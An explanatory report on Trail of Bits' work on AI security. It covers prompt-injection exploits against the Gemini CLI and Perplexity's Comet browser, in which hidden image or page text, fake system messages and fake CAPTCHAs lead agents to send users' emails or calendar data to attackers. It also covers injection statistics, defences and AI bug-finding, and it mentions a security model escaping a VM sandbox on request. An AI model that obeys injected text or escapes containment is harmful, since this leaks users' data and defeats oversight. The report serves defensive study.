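In the main demonstration, an instruction hidden in a picture made the Gemini command-line tool send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool was configured to approve every tool call without asking the user, who would otherwise have had a chance to stop the theft. Trail of Bits lists Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark in its disclosure record, but its post does not mention a reply or a fix from Google or Genspark.

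The firm advised companies to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users exactly what the model will see. Its more important recommendation was that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. That advice also applies to attacks that involve no shrinking. According to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, in October 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions from users of Perplexity's Comet browser by writing them in faint blue text on a yellow background. Comet's assistant extracted the text from a screenshot and treated it as a command.

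### The Comet review

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's assistant can read the page on screen and operate the browser for the user. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work, including tests from April 2025.

The engineers began with a threat model that divided Comet into two zones, the user's computer, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools moved data between the zones by fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history. The main risk was to private data on sites where the user was signed in. Anyone who could influence the assistant through a web page might be able to use its tools to take that data, so the engineers tried to get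 emails out of Gmail.

They found four techniques that worked, some of them more effective in combination.

| Technique | What the assistant mistook the page's text for |
|---|---|
| Summarization instructions | Directions for the task the user had set |
| Fake security mechanisms | A check it had to pass, such as a CAPTCHA |
| Fake system instructions | A message from the system that runs the assistant |
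| Fake user request | A new message from the user |

The firm describes five exploits that used these techniques. In each one, the user only asked for a summary of an attacker's page, and the assistant sent the user's emails to the attacker's server. One exploit contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the engineers corrected them, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. The assistant could evidently recognize some attacks, but its success depended on details that should not have mattered. The firm does not say how many attempts each exploit needed.

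Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the review helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity's own research for the details. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that treats anything from web pages, emails or uploaded files as untrusted. A separate model scans the raw content for injections. If it finds one, the system withholds the content and gives the agent a short explanation instead. The scanner caught 84% of the malicious pages in the team's benchmark. It did worse when attackers hid instructions in places it had not seen in training, and it did not cover images.

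Researchers continued to find flaws of the same kind after the audit. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet did not separate the user's instructions from the text of a web page. In their demonstration, hidden text made Comet fetch one-time passwords from the user's email, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) discussed another attack, which used a crafted link to get data from connected email and calendars. It concluded that AI systems were not ready to be personal assistants. Perplexity may well have closed the specific gaps Trail of Bits found, but the underlying weakness remained.

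### Missing isolation

Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which generally stops code on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent can get around this policy because it acts as the user, who can open both sites. In the Comet exploits, the attacker's page could not read Gmail directly, so it got the assistant to do so.

Trail of Bits found that several agentic browsers lacked isolation, and exploited this to spread false information and leak data between sites. The firm compared these attacks to decades-old flaws that web security specialists had spent years learning to prevent.

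### How often the attacks work

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed or how often anyone tries them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since provided evidence on both. The team, which includes Polley and others at Perplexity, studied pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Its benchmark contains more than 32,000 pages with injections from live websites, so attackers do use the technique. The team started from pages that automatic checks had flagged as suspicious, so this number does not show how common injections are on the web as a whole.

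When the team tried these injections on seven models acting as agents, they succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The team then let an automated attacker rewrite the injection after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. The team did not include newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in this part of the study.

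Trail of Bits' engineers also revise their attacks until they work, so their results are closer to the second set of figures. These results are better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than of what a typical user will encounter.

Better detection may not solve the problem. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test. False alarms are also common, because web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall detection score of the general-purpose models, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. The team's own small detector wrongly flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the page format.

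After the Comet review, Trail of Bits recommended threat modeling, regular injection tests, input checks, clear boundaries between instructions and outside content, and giving agents only the permissions they need. Limiting permissions is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it does not require the model to recognize an attack. If an agent has no access to email, a malicious page cannot use it to steal messages, but the agent also cannot look up the user's flight confirmation.

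## Can AI do the auditing?

Trail of Bits has also tried to use language models in its own audits. Its first trial, in 2023, failed. By March 2026, AI was the first to find about a fifth of the bugs the firm reported to clients, and a few months later the firm wrote that finding bugs was "now the easy part".

### Toucan

The four-month 2023 trial, Toucan, applied OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, to smart contracts. These are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023) describes tests of three concepts. The first was ownership, meaning who controls a contract. The second was re-entrancy, where a contract pays out before updating its records, so the recipient can call it again and withdraw the same money twice. The third was integer overflow, where a number exceeds the largest value a program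 can store and wraps around to a small one.

The engineers wrote chains of questions for Codex. To check ownership, they first asked whether calling some function could change the contract's owner. If Codex answered yes, they then asked whether anyone except the current owner could call that function. They counted a second yes as a finding.

| Concept | Small examples | Larger contracts |
|---|---|---|
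| Ownership | Passed 6 of 7 tests | 15 reports, 4 of them false |
| Integer overflow | Found 10 of 11, with 1 false alarm | 12 reports, 6 of them false |

The small examples made Codex look better than it was. The engineers had refined the ownership prompt until it passed six of the tests, and minor changes to those tests usually made it fail again. Some of the test material may also have been in Codex's training data.

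Codex could explain re-entrancy in words but did not seem to recognize it in code. Comments and variable names misled it, and it tended to answer yes, which added false alarms. The engineers also tried it on the narrower job of filtering out false alarms from Slither, the firm's tool for analyzing smart contracts without running them, but it could not do that reliably either.

Trail of Bits also gave Codex a blockchain test that the firm sometimes used in hiring. Codex failed. GPT-4, released a few days before the firm published its results, did better but also failed. The firm concluded that neither model could match human auditors. Its tests were small and informal because it only wanted to decide whether to keep developing Toucan. Still, half the overflow reports on larger contracts were false, so an auditor would have to redo the work.

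### How Buttercup works

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, required each team's cyber reasoning system to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs by itself. Trail of Bits' entry, Buttercup, was one of seven systems out of 42 to advance from the 2024 semifinal.

Buttercup finds flaws mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. If the program opens images, for example, a fuzzer might randomly change a few ordinary pictures and watch for crashes. But many random changes break the file format, so the program rejects the picture before running the code that might contain a flaw. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* explains that Buttercup combines the fuzzer with a language model that generates inputs. The model reads the code first, so its inputs are more likely to pass such checks, and the fuzzer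 then varies them.

Buttercup also uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysis tools index the program's functions and data types so the models can look up the code they need.

Once an input causes a crash, seven AI agents work together on a patch. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes the main steps as working out the cause, choosing a strategy, writing the fix and learning from failed attempts. Buttercup then rebuilds the program, tries the crashing inputs again and runs the project's own tests. It keeps revising the patch until the crash is gone and the tests pass.

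Michael Brown, who led the team, explained the design in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Brown thought language models were poor at finding a crashing input just by reading code, but good at small tasks with plenty of context. Brown had expected patching to be much harder for them, but it became the project's biggest success. Brown pointed out that the contest was somewhat easier than the general problem, because the models had already seen these open-source programs in training.

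### The 2025 final

The final lasted about 143 hours and had 48 scored challenges. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A correct patch earned up to 6 points and a crashing input up to 2, so the rules favored fixing flaws over finding them. Teams earned less for late answers and lost points for inaccuracy.

Buttercup came second and won $3 million. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, with about 90% accuracy, for about $40,000.

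| Team | Score | Correct share of patches | Total spending | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% | $31,800 | $151 |

The scores and patch accuracy come from Zhang and colleagues, and the spending figures from Trail of Bits. The firm's 90% figure must cover more than patches, since about one in five of Buttercup's patches was wrong. Buttercup, whose efficiency the firm called remarkable, cost much less per point than the winner but more than Theori's system. Its advantage over Theori was accuracy. Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and would otherwise have come second.

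Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined as many methods as it could, including eight different patching agents. Buttercup used fewer methods, and cheaper models without extended reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Buttercup largely stopped scoring after the third of seven phases. The likely cause was a challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space and was based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a problem with the length of a file name had also stopped Buttercup after 3 of 18 challenges in a practice round. Its final score is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws it could have found.

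The results for the whole field also need care, because the organizers had planted most of the flaws. Soon after the final, OpenSSF reported that the seven systems had together found 54 planted flaws, patching 43 of them, and 18 real ones. Zhang and colleagues later put the number of real flaws at 25, of which the systems patched 12.

Many of the planted flaws were not very difficult to find or fix. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 scored flaws by ordinary fuzzing. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly patched 33 when they gave it the crashing input. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", and the fix was to delete them. Still, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, probably because of their language models. The models were especially useful when a recent code change pointed to the flaw or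 when the input had to follow complicated rules.

The same tests showed that automated checks can miss bad patches. Claude Code's patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automated test, but experts rejected 20 of them. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause. One patch for an image library prevented a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The better contest systems made fewer such mistakes, but about a fifth of their patches were still wrong.

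All the finalists had to release their code. Trail of Bits also made a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop and set aside part of the prize for maintenance. There is little evidence of later use. Brown mentioned a few tiny outside contributions in the OpenSSF interview, but the program had been out for only about a month then.

### Rebuilding the firm around AI

Buttercup had to work without human help, but an auditor can direct a model and discard its mistakes. zkSecurity, another audit firm, says in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that this kind of work became much more practical around the end of 2025.

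Trail of Bits was reorganizing itself around AI at the time. In March 2026, Guido wrote in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)* that only about 5% of the staff had supported the effort a year earlier. He explained the resistance with psychological research showing that experts overrate their own judgment, feel that automation threatens their identity, and give up on a machine after seeing it make one mistake. Some of the doubt may also have been reasonable, since the firm had found these tools unreliable in its own trial two years before.

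The firm chose Claude Code as its standard tool and wrote rules on which AI products its staff could use on client code. It rated employees on their proficiency with AI, with consequences for those who stayed at the lowest level. It also held short hackathons, including one in which engineers had to let agents work without approving each action. Auditors turned their expertise into "skills", reusable instructions for agents on how to look for a particular kind of flaw, such as rounding errors in financial code. By March 2026 the firm had 201 skills and 84 specialized agents.

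Guido says that for certain clients, the firm went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. One auditor runs many agents across the whole codebase at once and then checks what they report. Across all clients, AI was the first to find about 20% of the bugs in the firm's reports, and an auditor validated every one.

The second figure better reflects the firm's ordinary work. It means that people or conventional tools still found about four in five bugs first. The figure of 200 applies only where the code and the scope of the job are suitable. Guido also does not break it down by severity, and 200 minor bugs could matter less to a client than one flaw that lets an outsider empty an account.

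Using agents also exposes the firm to the attacks it studies. A client's code could contain a prompt injection, and an agent that reads it has access to everything else in the project. Guido calls this an "existential question" for using AI on client code. For sensitive clients, the firm cuts off the agents' web access. It also runs agents in sandboxes, meant to isolate them from the rest of the computer. Later in 2026, its engineers asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox. It escaped three times. Trail of Bits says that in the last escape, the agent found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working attack.

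Smart contracts, the subject of the Toucan trial, were still difficult for AI in early 2026. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, retested models on a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, adding incidents too recent to be in the models' training data. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) reported in March that the models were less capable of real attacks than the original benchmark had suggested, though BlockSec thought they complemented human review well. Newer models may do better.

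### The Miden audit

Agents can also help before anyone reviews the code. Trail of Bits used them this way in a 2026 audit of Miden's zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. A zkVM runs a program and produces a short mathematical proof that it ran correctly, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. A mistake in the zkVM's rules might let someone prove a false result, such as a payment that never happened.

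The agents let the firm build custom analysis tools and formal models of the system before the review began. A formal model is a description of a system precise enough to reason about mathematically, and auditors can use one to look for cases where the rules permit something they should forbid. Auditors have long known how to build such models, but doing so for a single client can take too much time in a short audit. The firm says six months of building with agents helped it find real issues in Miden.

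### Patch the Planet

In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, which offers free security work to open-source projects. Engineers first ask the people who maintain a project where help would be most useful. They then search for flaws using OpenAI's models and its coding agent, Codex, which is far more capable than the model of the same name in the Toucan trial. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the models produce many false positives, so an engineer reviews every security finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineers also write and test patches, and the maintainers decide whether to accept them.

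The first week covered 19 projects, including the Python language and the download tool cURL. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which maintainers had merged. Some of the changes added tests or features instead of fixing flaws. The public total leaves out much of the work, because many projects take security reports privately.

One of the first results concerned zlib, a widely used compression library. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code and report whatever looked suspicious. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes a model that judged reading such heavily reviewed code again to be a poor use of effort and built a set of fuzzing tools instead. The firm estimated that this work would have taken a specialist two to three weeks. When the model found a crash that was extremely unlikely in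 real use, it noted the crash and moved on, and it later found more serious flaws. This was a big change from Buttercup, where engineers had designed the fuzzing process and given the models limited tasks within it.

The engineers also used Codex to compare cryptographic libraries that should behave identically. When two libraries treat the same security certificate differently, for example, at least one of them may have a bug. A third method was to search elsewhere for mistakes similar to a project's old vulnerabilities.

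### Is finding bugs the easy part?

After the first week, Trail of Bits argued that because models could now find real vulnerabilities quickly, the hard part of security work had become confirming them, judging their severity, writing acceptable patches and coordinating disclosure.

The project's later figures fit this claim. By November 5, 2026, engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Only 679 had a patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open. The remaining 1,376 issues, about two thirds of the total, still had no patch.

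Most of the backlog was therefore issues that still needed a patch, and far fewer were waiting for a maintainer to accept a finished one. That does not prove that patches are harder to write than bugs are to find, because the engineers may have spent more of their time searching, or held back patches to avoid overwhelming small projects. The count also excludes the work of rejecting false alarms, since it starts with issues that an engineer has already confirmed. Neither company gave the number of rejected findings in its announcement.

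The word "easy" also needs qualifying, because these searches combined specialized models with experienced engineers who set the goals and checked the results, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed. One maintainer said Patch the Planet had found security bugs that several audits and an extensive search with language models had missed. A later search could likewise find bugs that Patch the Planet missed.

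That comment is one of nine unsigned testimonials that the firm chose for its website. The maintainers describe the reports as accurate and much better than the other AI-generated reports they receive. One said the patches needed only "minor tweaks". Another expected to take a while to get through all the findings, which supports the firm's point about where the work is now.

Evidence from outside the project gives more reason for caution about patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that had passed automated tests. They also approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged, so rejection does not always mean a change is bad. The study covered general programming, not security fixes.

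1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that when models received guidance of mixed accuracy, only 26% of their patches removed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Trail of Bits replied that the benchmark misrepresented AI patching, and cited patches from its own consulting work and from Patch the Planet. In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, flyingpenguin objected that the study had no human baseline and that its automatic grader was wrong about one time in three. With errors that frequent, the exact figure of 26% is doubtful.

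The same critic describes a case from freenginx, a web server that was among the first projects in Patch the Planet. Its maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which contained a bug that let anyone connecting to the server crash it. The 472 merged patches are good evidence that maintainers found the work useful, but weaker evidence that every fix is correct, since maintainers can make mistakes too.

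Trail of Bits is now trying to speed up this stage too. It has released two plugins for coding agents, one that develops patches and one that checks whether a patch has broken anything else. It also uses Codex to adapt fixes for older versions of a program, which it says has cut the time per fix from days to hours. People still review those fixes before submitting them.
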